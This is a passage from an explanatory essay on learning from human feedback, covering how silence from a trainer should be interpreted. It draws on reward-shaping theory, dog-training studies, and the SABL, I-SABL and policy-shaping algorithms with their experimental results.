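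Even a direct test of constant criticism would not quite test punishment-focused training, because a punishment-focused trainer stays silent after correct steps. When silence counts as 0, a flawless trip brings no penalty, so the learner has a reason to give up only if it expects to make mistakes. Giving up is therefore most likely early in training, when mistakes are common. A learner that gives up then also loses the practice that would have reduced its penalties on the trip.

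Knox and Stone's remedies might also help with this problem but, based on the arithmetic, they seem to depend on what the trainer does when the learner quits. We can return to the slipping robot, scoring silence as 0 and assuming that in the continuing version switching off takes one step and returns the robot to the start.

| How the robot evaluates its choices | Keep going | Quit, with punishment | Quit, with silence |
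|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic task, γ = 1 | −1.2 | −1 | 0 |
| Myopic, γ = 0 | −0.2 | −1 | 0 |
| Continuing task, average per step | −0.2 | −1 | 0 |

If the trainer gives one punishment for quitting, the far-sighted robot in the episodic task still quits, because that punishment reduces its total reward less than the trip would. With either remedy, the same punishment is enough to keep it going. If the trainer says nothing when the robot quits, it quits whether or not either remedy is used. A trainer might well say nothing, since a robot that has switched itself off is no longer doing anything to comment on.

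An experimenter could measure avoidance by giving the robot a button that ends the episode and comparing how often it presses the button with trainers who only punish and with trainers who also praise. The comparison would show whether criticism was making it quit.

### Turning feedback into potentials

Human feedback is usually about actions and can change during training, so it doesn't naturally fit a fixed potential for each state. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, builds on earlier extensions that let potentials depend on the action and change over time. Its method is meant to turn any extra reward into potentials automatically.

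Call the extra reward A(s, a). The learner keeps a second set of value estimates, Φ(s, a), trained on the negative of A. Once these settle, on average

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the next action. Rearranging gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a)

The left-hand side has the form of potential-based shaping, and the right-hand side is the extra reward the designer or trainer wanted to give.

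Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on a simplified version of the bicycle problem. A learner had to cross a 20 × 20 grid from one corner to the opposite corner, and the program rewarded it only for arriving. The extra reward was +1 for every move right or down and nothing for moves left or up. If this reward is added directly, the learner can collect more of it by looping than by taking the direct route. Alternating right and left forever is worth about 50 at γ = 0.99, while the extra reward along the direct route is worth about 33. In 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the learner that received the extra reward directly got worse over time as it discovered such loops. The learner with the converted reward learned faster than one with no extra reward.

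They also tested learners on a cart that had to keep a pole upright for up to 10,000 steps. In this task, a repeating loop of rewarded moves is close to what the designer wants, and adding the extra reward directly did much less harm. With the best discount factor for each method, learners at the end of training balanced the pole for an average of 5,115 steps without extra reward, 9,511 with the reward added directly and 9,982 with the converted version.

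However, the claim that this conversion always preserves the best policy is doubtful. The argument by Harutyunyan and colleagues relies on Φ starting at 0, so that there is nothing to correct for when the learner chooses an action. But once the learner has practised, Φ is no longer 0 and differs between actions. If the converted reward really equals A on average once learning has settled, the learner maximises the programmed reward plus A, just as if the designer had added A directly. The loops could then become attractive again. The designer could prevent this by adding the current value of Φ back to each action's value before the learner chooses. The grid experiment shows that the conversion avoided loops for 100 episodes, but not what would happen in the long run.

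Even a perfect conversion would need a value for A at every step, so someone would still have to choose a value for silence. In their experiments, Harutyunyan and colleagues reward the actions they want to encourage and treat the absence of reward as implicit punishment. This suits a reward-focused trainer but misreads a punishment-focused one, whose silence usually means approval. A trainer who gradually falls silent also makes A inconsistent, since the same action gets praise early on and no feedback later. Harutyunyan and colleagues leave inconsistent human advice to future work.

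Converting feedback into potentials protects a task only if the task already has its own reward. If the robot has a programmed reward for reaching the kitchen, a trainer's one-sided feedback, properly converted, cannot make circling or quitting the best policy. If the trainer is the only source of feedback, the programmed reward is 0 everywhere and every policy is equally good. Potentials would preserve that tie, so the trainer's praise, punishment and silence would have no lasting effect on which policy was best.

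## What do animal trainers know about withholding reward?

What a missing treat means to a dog depends on which actions have earned the dog treats before. A trainer can't choose that meaning the way the designer of a learning program chooses what score silence gets. Trainers therefore plan when to reward and when to hold back, and psychologists have long studied how animals respond.

### Four operant procedures

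*Operant conditioning* means changing how often an animal does something by controlling what happens afterwards. Its terms, which the psychologist B. F. Skinner developed in the 1930s, differ from everyday usage. As *Dogs are more pessimistic* explains, *reinforcement* makes a behaviour more likely and *punishment* makes it less likely. Either is *positive* if the trainer applies something and *negative* if the trainer withdraws something. The examples below come from *Does training method matter?* by Vieira de Castro, Fuchs and colleagues (2020), who filmed classes at dog schools in Portugal.

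| | Trainer applies something | Trainer withdraws something |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour becomes more frequent | Positive reinforcement: a treat after the dog sits | Negative reinforcement: pulling the collar up and letting go once the dog sits |
| Behaviour becomes less frequent | Positive punishment: a jerk on the leash after an unwanted action | Negative punishment: stopping the walk when the dog pulls on the leash |

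People often say "negative reinforcement" when they mean punishment, but the two have opposite effects. Releasing pressure on a dog's collar when it sits is negative reinforcement, because the relief makes the dog sit more readily next time. Whether an action counts as reinforcement or punishment depends on its effect, not on the trainer's intention. If an owner shouts at a dog for jumping up and the dog jumps more because it enjoys the attention, the shouting was reinforcement. For this reason, Vieira de Castro and colleagues call the procedures they saw "intended" punishment and "intended" reinforcement.

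Silence doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Peng, Loftin and colleagues, in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, give withholding a treat as an example of negative punishment, but a trainer who withholds a treat takes nothing away. If a dog has never earned a treat by spinning, it loses nothing when it spins and gets none. Withholding can therefore discourage only a dog that has come to expect a reward.

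Loftin and colleagues likewise match punishment-focused training with positive punishment and negative reinforcement. This treats silence after a correct action as the removal of something unpleasant, but in their dog task there was nothing unpleasant to remove. Silence can bring relief if a warning comes first. *Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods* (Johnson and Wynne, 2024) describes an early laboratory experiment in which a light went out shortly before a shock came through the floor of a box. The dogs first learned to jump a barrier when the shock began, then to jump as soon as the light went out. They got no treat for jumping early, but they avoided a shock they had reason to expect.

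### Extinction and partial reward

*Extinction* is the fading of a behaviour after its reward stops. Suppose a dog has learned to sit by the kitchen door for a biscuit. If the biscuits stop, the dog will probably keep sitting there for a while, perhaps more insistently at first, then less and less. It has not forgotten the habit, though. After a break of a few days it may well try again, and a single biscuit can quickly bring the behaviour back.

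The speed of extinction depends on the *schedule of reinforcement*, the rule for which correct actions earn a reward. Continuous reinforcement rewards every correct action. A fixed-ratio schedule might reward every fifth one, while a variable-ratio schedule might reward one in five on average, so the animal can't predict which. Animals usually learn a behaviour more slowly on partial schedules like these, but they also keep it up for longer once the rewards end, which psychologists call the *partial reinforcement extinction effect*. A dog used to getting a biscuit every day can notice the first missed one, but a dog used to getting one every week or so may keep sitting by the door for a month before it notices that the biscuits have stopped.

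A simple averaging learner does the opposite. If it scores silence as zero, its value for an action settles near the average reward, so an action rewarded half the time starts extinction with a value of about 0.5 instead of 1 and fades sooner. M−0, the algorithm that ignores silence, never extinguishes a behaviour under any reward schedule.

To persist as animals do, a learner needs to record how often successes used to earn rewards and use that record to judge whether a run of unrewarded successes is unusual. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that rewards have ended for good, or odds of 1 to 99. If a proportion p of successes used to earn a reward, each unrewarded success multiplies those odds by 1/(1 − p). With p at 50%, the odds double each time and pass even at the seventh unrewarded success. The table compares this learner with one that uses a fixed step size of 0.1.

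| Successes rewarded during training | Averaging learner: misses until the value is below 0.05 | Learner that tests for a change: misses until "rewards have ended" is the likelier explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28 | 2 |
| 50% | 22 | 7 |
| 10% | 7 | 44 |

Changing the step size, the threshold or the initial suspicion changes the figures but not the order within each column. Only the second learner persists longest after being rewarded least often.

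Memory of the last outcome could have a similar effect. An animal on a partial schedule has often gone unrewarded, tried again and then got a reward, which an animal rewarded every time has never experienced. A program could learn to keep trying in the same way if its state included whether its previous success was rewarded.

Neither addition would teach a program that silence means approval. A more persistent learner takes longer to conclude that the rewards have ended, but what it should do then depends on why the trainer stopped giving them.

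### How trainers use silence

In clicker training, the trainer uses a small device that makes a short, sharp sound. The trainer first clicks and immediately gives the dog food, repeating this many times until the dog looks for food whenever it hears a click. The click is now a *conditioned reward*, which the dog values because food follows it. The trainer can click at the moment the dog's elbows touch the floor as it lies down, whereas a treat may take two or three seconds to reach the dog, which may be on its feet again by then.

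The trainer then clicks and feeds the dog after every success. If the dog can't yet do the whole task, the trainer rewards rough attempts at first and gradually accepts only better ones, a process called *shaping*. Once the dog lies down reliably, the trainer can reward it less often and unpredictably, so that it keeps lying down on days without food. After an error, the trainer doesn't click, give a treat or scold the dog.

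In the early stage, silence means "not that", which is the opposite of silent approval. The dog can interpret a missing click this way because the trainer has rewarded every success.

Once the trainer thins the rewards, silence is no longer a reliable sign of error. Suppose the dog now responds correctly to 90 commands in 100, and the trainer rewards a third of the correct responses. The dog gets 30 rewards, 60 silences after correct responses and 10 silences after errors. A program that had learned in the early stage to read silence as an error would misread 60 of the 70 silences. Peng and colleagues similarly note that in dog training, no feedback can mean either that the dog should try something else or that it should keep going and will eventually get a reward. A dog can continue through the silences because it has learned that rewards come only some of the time, whereas the averaging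 program has learned only a lower value for the behaviour.

### Rewards for commands, punishment for prohibitions

Ordinary dog owners use punishment much more than clicker trainers do. Hiby, Rooney and Bradshaw (2004), in *Dog training methods*, handed out 600 questionnaires in two English counties, mostly to people walking their dogs, and analysed 326 of the replies. About 20% of owners reported only reward-based methods, 10% only punishment and 60% both. The rest used other methods or named none. The task made a large difference:

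| What the owner was teaching | Used punishment | Used reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coming when called | 1.9% | 77.8% |
| Sitting on command | 0.4% | 75.2% |
| Giving up an object | 29.8% | 63.3% |
| Walking to heel | 26.2% | 45.2% |
| Toilet training | 11.6% | 39.1% |
| Not stealing food or objects | 83.6% | 7.3% |
| Not chewing household objects | 78.5% | 4.3% |

Owners mostly rewarded dogs for obeying commands and punished them for breaking prohibitions. Unlike a dog that comes when called, a dog that walks past a shoe without chewing it gives its owner no definite moment to reward. Silent approval may therefore be common with prohibitions, even among people who reward generously when teaching commands.

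The wording of the questions probably exaggerates the contrast. Hiby and colleagues asked owners how they had trained their dogs to sit or come, but asked how they reacted when their dogs chewed or stole things. The second kind of question tends to prompt answers about punishment, so an owner who sometimes praised the dog for leaving a shoe alone might not have mentioned it.

### Effects on learning

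Owners in the same survey rated their dogs' obedience from 1 to 5 on each task and overall. Dogs whose owners had used reward for more of the tasks got higher total ratings, though the correlation was weak (0.26). The number of tasks that owners had taught with punishment was not significantly related to obedience. Even for chewing and stealing, owners who used punishment did not report more obedient dogs. Hiby and colleagues point out that obedience may have led to the use of reward, since owners may find it easier to reward a dog that is already obedient. Owners also reported both their methods and their dogs' obedience, so those who were fond of their dogs might have described both too favourably.

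China, Mills and Cooper (2020), in *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars*, measured obedience from video instead. They studied three groups of 21 dogs with problems such as chasing livestock or not coming back when called. Trainers nominated by collar manufacturers taught one group with electronic collars, which deliver a shock by remote control, and another group without them. Trainers from an association that opposes the collars taught the third group, mainly with food rewards. Each dog had up to 150 minutes of training over five days, and the people scoring the videos did not know which group each dog was in.

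| | Shock collar | Same trainers, no shocks | Reward-based trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came at the first command | 71.0% | 72.4% | 82.5% |
| Sat at the first command | 76.8% | 72.7% | 83.5% |
| Did not come at all | 2.7% | 3.2% | 2.1% |

The reward-based group did significantly better at the first command, but the groups did not differ in how often dogs disobeyed altogether. The first two columns are the fairest test of the collar, because the same trainers taught both groups and dogs were assigned at random. In that comparison, the collar made no clear difference. The third group had different trainers, who worked in spring instead of winter and gave food about five times as often, so its better results could reflect their skill or the season as well as their method.

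The study is also weaker evidence about learning than it appears. The share of commands the dogs obeyed did not change significantly over the five days, so the differences may have existed from the start. In a commentary on *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars*, Sargisson and McLean (2021) argue that its conclusions go well beyond its results. One of their objections, according to Johnson and Wynne, is that nobody measured the dogs' behaviour before training. Owners had sought help for chasing in 51 of the 63 cases, but the results concern coming and sitting.

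Johnson and Wynne recruited 30 pet dogs, kept those that consistently ran after a fast-moving lure, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The same two trainers taught all the dogs to stop at the word "banana". One group received shocks for continuing to chase the lure. The other two received food for stopping; the lure moved fast from the start for one group and slowly at first for the other.

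Every dog in the shock group stopped chasing the lure within two sessions. None chased it in the first three tests, though 67% did in a fourth test in an unfamiliar arena. Every dog in both food groups chased it in every training session and test.

The shock group's training relied on silent approval. Once a dog had stopped rushing at the lure, the trainer said "banana" if the dog came too close to it. A dog that turned away got no further feedback, while one that kept going heard the word again and got a shock. Silence was enough to keep the dogs turning away, at least in the arena where they had learned to do it.

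Both trainers used shock collars in their own work and may have been less practised at stopping a chase with food alone. The experiment also gave the food method only a few days, and Johnson and Wynne acknowledge that methods without shocks take longer. *The use of electronic collars for training domestic dogs* (Blackwell, Bolster and colleagues, 2012) describes an English survey in which owners reported more success with reward than with collars for recall and chasing problems. However, owners choose their own method, and those whose dogs are most determined to chase may be the most likely to buy a collar.

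The lure experiment and the study of recall do not necessarily conflict. A dog learning to come when called has to find one correct action among many, and a reward identifies it. Learning not to chase only requires the dog to avoid one action. Punishment identifies that action just as directly, and silence after any other action correctly indicates that it is acceptable. In New Zealand, trainers teach hunting dogs to avoid kiwi, a protected flightless bird, by giving them a shock when they touch a stuffed or frozen one. Records of nearly 1,200 dogs, which Johnson and Wynne review, show that 89% needed only one shock in their first session. Those records can't show how well the dogs behaved around live birds.

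### Effects on welfare

A method can teach quickly and still harm the dog. Vieira de Castro and colleagues compared 92 dogs from seven schools. At two schools, more than three-quarters of the procedures the researchers counted were unpleasant ones, such as leash jerks. At two others the share was between a fifth and two-fifths, and at the remaining three it was zero.

Dogs licked their lips, a common sign of stress, about 56 times per recorded session at the harshest schools, 18 times at the mixed schools and 4 times at the reward-only schools. In saliva samples from 31 of the dogs, the stress hormone cortisol averaged 0.15 micrograms per decilitre at home and 0.26 after training for dogs from the harshest schools. For dogs from the reward-only schools, it averaged 0.13 both times.

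Vieira de Castro and colleagues also tested the dogs away from their schools. Each dog learned that a bowl on one side of a room always held food and one on the other side never did. The experimenters then placed an empty bowl at points in between and timed the dog's approach. Dogs from the harshest schools were slower than dogs from the reward-only schools, which the researchers interpret as pessimism. But these dogs were slower wherever the bowl stood, even on the side that always held food, so they may just have been less keen on food or slower to move. *Dogs are more pessimistic* reports a similar result for dogs whose owners use two or more unpleasant methods.

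Owners had chosen the schools themselves, and the groups differed in the dogs' breeds and ages, so the comparison can't prove that the training caused the stress. *The Welfare Consequences and Efficacy of Training Pet Dogs* (Cooper, Cracknell and colleagues, 2014) used the same 63-dog design as the recall study. According to Johnson and Wynne's summary, dogs with shock collars yawned more and made more sudden movements away from the trainer than dogs in the reward-based group, but the reward-based group had the highest cortisol in saliva. In their own experiment, Johnson and Wynne saw few signs of stress in any group apart from yelps when dogs received shocks.

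Predictability also seems to matter. In another experiment that Johnson and Wynne describe, laboratory beagles received shocks for approaching simulated prey, for approaching it after the command "here", or at arbitrary moments. Cortisol rose most in the dogs that received arbitrary shocks and least in those that received shocks for any approach to the prey. Dogs in that last group could avoid shocks by staying away from the prey, so for them the absence of a shock was a dependable sign of safety.

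### Do dog trainers treat software like a dog?

Loftin and colleagues expected people who had trained dogs to use the same reward-focused approach in the experiments. Volunteers rated their dog-training experience on a four-point scale from none to expert. In the first study, those with more experience used reward-focused training significantly more often, while those with none leaned towards balanced training. In the second study, most experienced volunteers were again reward-focused, but the link was less clear because almost everyone had some experience.

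On Mechanical Turk, people with dog-training experience were reward-focused about equally often whether the screen showed a robot or a dog. This weakly suggests that they were applying a general habit rather than responding to the picture of a dog.

### Where the comparison with software fails

The virtual dog gets all its reward from the trainer, but a real dog also has its own motives. Chasing a lure is exciting whether or not anyone approves, so withholding a treat won't extinguish the behaviour. To compete, food has to be worth more to the dog than the chase, and it may have failed in the lure experiment because it wasn't. The closest software equivalent is a learner that also receives a programmed reward, such as points in Pac-Man.

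A program like M+0 responds to a punishment by lowering the value of one action in one situation, but a dog may also come to fear the field, the trainer or anything else that was present. Johnson and Wynne tried to prevent this by having the trainer and owner walk around the arena with the dog between sessions. They also review a study in which police and working dogs that had received shocks showed more stress than others, even in a park unconnected with their training. A frightened dog may stop trying new actions, and then the trainer has no correct ones to reward.

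A dog can refuse to continue at any time, whereas a program keeps choosing actions for as long as it runs unless its designer gives it a way to quit. Four dogs stopped cooperating partway through the bowl test run by Vieira de Castro and colleagues. Three of them came from reward-only schools, so these refusals don't suggest that punishment makes dogs give up. During lessons, however, dogs at the harshest schools turned away from their owner or trainer about three times per recorded session, compared with 0.4 times at the reward-only schools.

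## Can a learner work out what a trainer's silence means?

A dog learns from experience what a missing treat means. A program can do something similar if it has a model of when its trainer stays silent. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, introduced two algorithms that use such a model. SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) must be given the trainer's strategy in advance, while I-SABL infers it during training.

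### A model of the trainer

The model splits the trainer's response into two steps. The trainer first judges whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε, then either presses a button or stays silent. After an action they judged correct, they stay silent with probability μ+ and otherwise give a reward. After an action they judged incorrect, they stay silent with probability μ− and otherwise give a punishment. A punishment-focused trainer has a high μ+ and a low μ−, and a reward-focused trainer has the reverse.

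| Feedback | Probability if the action was correct | Probability if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) | ε(1 − μ+) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ−) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ−) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− | εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− |

For each state, SABL stores the probability that each action is the one the trainer wants, starting with equal probabilities. After each step, it multiplies each action's probability by how likely the feedback it just received would be if that action were the right one. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The next time it reaches that state, it takes the most probable action.

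Suppose ε = 0.05, μ+ = 0.9 and μ− = 0.1, as for a strongly punishment-focused trainer. The probability of silence is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86 after a correct action and 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14 after a wrong one. The dog can run to any of four edges, each with a 25% probability of being the correct one. It runs left, and the trainer says nothing. The left edge now has a weight of 0.25 × 0.86 = 0.215, and the other three have 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.035 each. Dividing by the total of 0.32 gives the left edge a probability of 67%. If the dog runs left again and the trainer stays silent, the probability rises to 93%.

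The same program would respond differently if its designer had programmed it to assume another strategy. The table gives the chosen edge's probability after a single response, starting from 25%.

| Feedback | Punishment-focused (μ+ = 0.9, μ− = 0.1) | Balanced (both 0.1) | Reward-focused (μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Silence | 67% | 25% | 5% |
| Punishment | 2% | 2% | 2% |

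Only the middle row depends on the strategy. A reward multiplies the odds that the action is right by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 here, and a punishment divides them by 19, whatever μ+ and μ− are. For the punishment-focused trainer, silence multiplies the odds by 0.86/0.14, or about 6. Silence would be as strong evidence as a reward only if the trainer always stayed silent after actions they judged correct and never after ones they judged wrong.

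SABL avoids some of the problems that come from treating feedback as a score. When a trainer who never praises has punished all four edges once, one of them by mistake, M−0 cannot break the tie. SABL also returns to a 25% probability for each edge, but the next silent run raises the correct edge to 67%. Less warm praise does no harm either, because SABL treats all rewards the same, whatever their size.

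This inference depends on the assumed strategy, though. Suppose a program set up for a punishment-focused trainer is paired with Ben, who mostly rewards successes and ignores mistakes. The dog runs to a wrong edge, and Ben stays silent, as he does after 86% of wrong runs. The program raises the probability that this edge is correct to 67%, so the dog runs there again, and after a second silence the probability is 93%. That is as high as the probability it gave the right edge with the other trainer. Ben punishes about one wrong run in ten, but each punishment cancels fewer than two silences, so the dog is unlikely to recover.

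### Inferring the strategy

I-SABL infers the trainer's strategy from entry points where explicit feedback has already shown which edge is correct. It can do this because a reward or a punishment means the same thing under every strategy. This works even if the trainer never praises, because once three of the four edges have been punished, the remaining one must be correct.

For example, suppose the program considers only the three strategies in the table above and starts with equal probability on each. The dog makes a run already established as correct, and the trainer says nothing. The chance of that silence is 0.86 with the punishment-focused trainer, 0.10 with the balanced one and 0.14 with the reward-focused one. The probability that the trainer is punishment-focused rises from 33% to 78%, and a second such silence raises it to 96%. The program can then treat silence as evidence that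 an action is correct at entry points where it has had little explicit feedback.

In the dog task, I-SABL allows μ+ and μ− to take any value from 0 to 1 and regards all combinations as equally likely beforehand. It starts with a guess at the policy, works out how well each combination would explain the feedback so far, and uses the result to improve its guess. It repeats this until the policy stops changing, a procedure that statisticians call expectation maximisation. In each state, it chooses the action with the highest value of

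α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

where the counts are for that action in that state. Leaving out a factor common to both terms, α is the logarithm of (1 − ε)/ε, or 2.9 at ε = 0.05. β is the logarithm of the probability of silence after a correct action divided by its probability after a wrong one, averaged over the possible strategies. If the program were certain that it had the punishment-focused trainer above, β would be +1.8. It would be −1.8 for the reward-focused trainer and 0 for the balanced one. I-SABL therefore does give silence a score, but the score comes from the trainer's record and can change sign.

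### Results with volunteers and simulated trainers

The second volunteer study by Loftin and colleagues compared I-SABL with a version of SABL that assumed a balanced trainer and so ignored silence. Of the 43 participants, 26 finished training at least one dog. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL (p < 0.01). The two algorithms took about the same time to get half or three-quarters of the entry points right, and I-SABL did better only after that. We would expect this if I-SABL first needs explicit feedback to identify the trainer's strategy.

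However, the study provides little evidence about silent approval. In most sessions the trainer began as reward-focused, and in only one was the trainer punishment-focused in either half. I-SABL's advantage with real people must therefore have come mostly from treating silence as a sign of error. SABL learned more slowly in the second study than in the first, where it reached a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions. Loftin and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of reward-focused trainers in the second study.

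The evidence about punishment-focused trainers comes from simulations. Loftin and colleagues had a program play the trainer in a 15 by 15 grid, where the learner had to reach a goal. There were 48 possible goals and two kinds of obstacle, and the learner might have to avoid either kind, both or neither, which made 48 × 4 = 192 possible tasks. The researchers worked out the best policy for each task beforehand, and the learner had to identify the right policy from feedback alone.

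This avoids the circling and quitting that one-sided feedback can cause when actions have consequences. The learner uses each response to judge which of the 192 policies the trainer has in mind, rather than adding up feedback over a trip. None of those policies involves collecting praise in a loop or giving up.

The table shows the average number of steps before the learner identified the right policy, with the number of explicit signals in brackets.

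| Learner | Balanced trainer | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 44.4 (39.1) | 68.7 (54.1) | 76.2 (14.8) |
| SABL, assuming balanced | 46.7 (40.5) | 152.8 (71.4) | 190.9 (37.4) |
| SABL, assuming reward-focused | 67.3 (60.0) | 65.0 (50.8) | failed in most runs |
| SABL, assuming punishment-focused | 65.6 (58.1) | failed in most runs | 51.3 (11.1) |

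With the punishment-focused trainer, ignoring silence more than doubled the number of steps, and giving it the opposite meaning usually made learning impossible. I-SABL needed 14.8 explicit signals from this trainer, compared with 39.1 from the balanced one. As the learner improves, a punishment-focused trainer has fewer mistakes to comment on, but the learner continues to learn from the silence if it interprets it correctly.

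Not knowing the trainer's strategy seems to have slowed I-SABL, since SABL with the correct assumption took 51.3 steps, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (±25.4 for I-SABL and ±17.9 for SABL). The test also favoured I-SABL because the simulated trainer fit the learner's assumptions more neatly than real trainers do: it followed the model exactly, never changed its habits, and used one of the three strategies that the learner was considering.

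### Policy shaping

SABL is one of several methods that treat feedback as information about the right policy. Another is Advise, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping* (2013) for learners that also receive a programmed reward, such as points in a game. Cederborg and colleagues later tested it, with C as the chance that a teacher's label is correct. For each action, Advise multiplies the probability based on the labels by the probability based on the learner's own experience. If experience favours left over right by 60% to 40%, and the labels favour right over left by 70% to 30%, the products are 0.18 for left and 0.28 for right. Rescaled to add up to 1, these give the learner a 61% chance of going right.

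If only one action is right in each state, Advise treats labels just as SABL treats rewards and punishments, with C in place of 1 − ε. The two methods differ in how they treat silence. Griffith and colleagues in effect assume a balanced trainer, who is equally likely to give feedback after right and wrong actions. Silence therefore carries no information, and the probability of feedback, L, does not appear in the Advise formula.

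They tested Advise with a simulated teacher in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, a game about crossing a road. Their scale runs from 0 for a learner without a teacher to 1 for the highest possible total reward. When the teacher labelled every move correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while adding the feedback to the game's reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher labelled half of the moves and got 80% of those labels right, Advise scored 0.13 in Pac-Man, slightly below the 0.17 for added reward, but 0.22 in Frogger, well above the 0.05 for added reward.

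Missing feedback may do less harm than wrong feedback. In simulations for *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), more frequent advice hardly improved the learner's results, but more consistent advice improved them considerably. When the advice was often wrong, giving more of it made the results slightly worse. A learner that misreads silence in effect adds wrong advice to its data. Without good evidence about the trainer's strategy, ignoring silence is probably safer than guessing what it means.

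### What Pac-Man's teachers meant by silence

Cederborg and colleagues tested policy shaping with 26 human teachers, who were silent 30% of the time on average. The teachers watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. They rated the first two videos without any instructions about silence. The researchers then told 13 of them that Pac-Man would count silence as "good" and the other 13 that it would count silence as "bad". Both groups next rated mirror images of the same two videos, so they judged the same moves again in games that looked different.

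To measure the quality of the feedback, Cederborg and colleagues gave each teacher's evaluations to new learners, which then practised for 1,000 games. The average scores over those games were as follows.

| Source of feedback | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
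| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

Telling teachers that silence meant "good" made their feedback less useful on both boards, while telling them that it meant "bad" made little difference. Boredom might explain some of the decline in the first group, because everyone had already rated the videos once without these instructions. But the second group had also done this, and its feedback hardly got worse.

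A possible explanation is that the instructions also changed what the two keys meant. The first group had to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, while the second had to keep "bad" for serious mistakes. The first group would therefore have judged more strictly and marked some acceptable moves as bad. The lower scores may come from these harsher labels and have little to do with silence.

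The differences are also less certain than the narrow confidence intervals in the paper suggest. Cederborg and colleagues ran 30 learners on each person's data and counted every run as a separate observation. The intervals therefore show how much the learners varied, but 13 other teachers might have produced rather different averages.

Cederborg and colleagues then took the evaluations people had given without instructions about silence and varied only how the learner interpreted the gaps. Counting silence as "good" gave the best results on both boards. Even when teachers had been following the instruction that silence meant "bad", counting it as "good" gave better results than counting it as "bad". The survey by Zhang and colleagues cites this study as showing that a learner has to adjust its interpretation to the instructions, but the learner in it did better by ignoring them.

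Treating silence as approval can help a learner even when the teacher didn't mean approval. Cederborg and colleagues also made up two sets of evaluations without any teacher, one that labelled every move in the videos "good" and one that labelled every move "bad". The learner did significantly better with the first. The people who recorded the games sometimes won, whereas a player that moves at random almost always dies, so a learner that has not yet tried much benefits from copying the recorded moves, whatever the teacher thought of them.

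Counting silence as "good" could help for the same reason. A fairer test would use videos in which most of the moves are bad. If teachers' silence means approval, counting it as "good" should still help, because teachers would mostly leave good moves without comment. If counting silence as "good" helped only because the play was good, it should make no difference with these videos, or do harm. Cederborg and colleagues call for experiments in tasks with a different balance of good and bad actions. They also suggest that silence may mean different things for different teachers, a possibility I-SABL was designed to handle.

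### When the strategy changes

SABL and I-SABL assume that μ+ and μ− stay the same throughout training. Few volunteers in the dog task changed strategy, but the sessions were short. A trainer who praises less as the learner improves would violate the assumption.

SABL can then unlearn correct behaviour, much as a learner that scores silence as zero does. Suppose its designer has set it to assume a reward-focused trainer, with the same numbers as before. Two rewards multiply the odds for the correct edge by 19 × 19 = 361. The trainer is now satisfied and stops praising. Each silence divides the odds by about 6, so after four silent runs the correct edge is rated less likely than the edges the dog has not tried, and the dog switches to one of those.

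I-SABL can change its estimate of the trainer's strategy, but it gives old runs as much weight as new ones. Suppose the trainer rewards 20 runs known to be correct, then falls silent after correct runs. Each reward makes the reward-focused strategy nine times more likely relative to the punishment-focused one, and each silence makes it about six times less likely, so it takes 25 silences for the punishment-focused strategy to become the more likely of the two. If the program reduced the weight of its old evidence by 10% at each run, seven silences would be enough. However, its estimate would be less reliable for trainers whose habits don't change, because it would have less evidence to use at any time.

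Loftin and colleagues suggest extending the model to cover trainers who change strategy. One way would be to let μ+ rise with the learner's recent accuracy, so that the learner expects less praise as it improves.

### When the trainer isn't watching

If the learner can't tell when the trainer has left the room, every silence is weaker evidence, because an absent trainer is silent after every action. If the punishment-focused trainer from the earlier example is away half the time, the chance of silence is 0.93 after a correct action and 0.57 after a wrong one. A single silence then raises the probability that the chosen edge is correct from 25% to only 35%, compared with 67% when the trainer is always watching.

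Faulkner and colleagues built a version of policy shaping that takes the trainer's attention into account. The robot records which actions the trainer has seen and which have received more positive than negative feedback. While the trainer is watching, the robot spends about half its moves on actions the trainer has not seen yet and half on approved ones. When it is alone, it chooses approved actions if any are available and otherwise uses ordinary policy shaping.

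They tested it in a simulation in which the robot had to push a cup to a spot at the edge of a table without knocking it off. When the trainer watched only 20 of the 100 attempts, in two sessions of ten, the robot collected 44% more reward than with ordinary policy shaping. The advantage shrank to 26% when the trainer watched half the attempts and to 6% when the trainer watched all of them.

A small trial with a real robot was inconclusive. Ten participants watched the robot for most of its first 20 attempts and sat behind a curtain for the others. The two methods did not differ significantly over those 20 attempts (p = 0.79). Faulkner and colleagues then continued each robot's training in simulation up to 150 attempts. The attention-aware method performed better, but the difference was still not significant (p = 0.085).

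The robot did not have to detect attention in either experiment, because the schedule was fixed in advance. It also learned nothing from an attentive trainer's silence. It records a silently approved action as seen but never as approved, so a robot with a trainer who only punishes would have no approved actions to fall back on when left alone. Combining the two ideas should work better. The robot could use a camera to discard silences while nobody was looking, then use I-SABL to interpret the rest.

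### When there is too little explicit feedback

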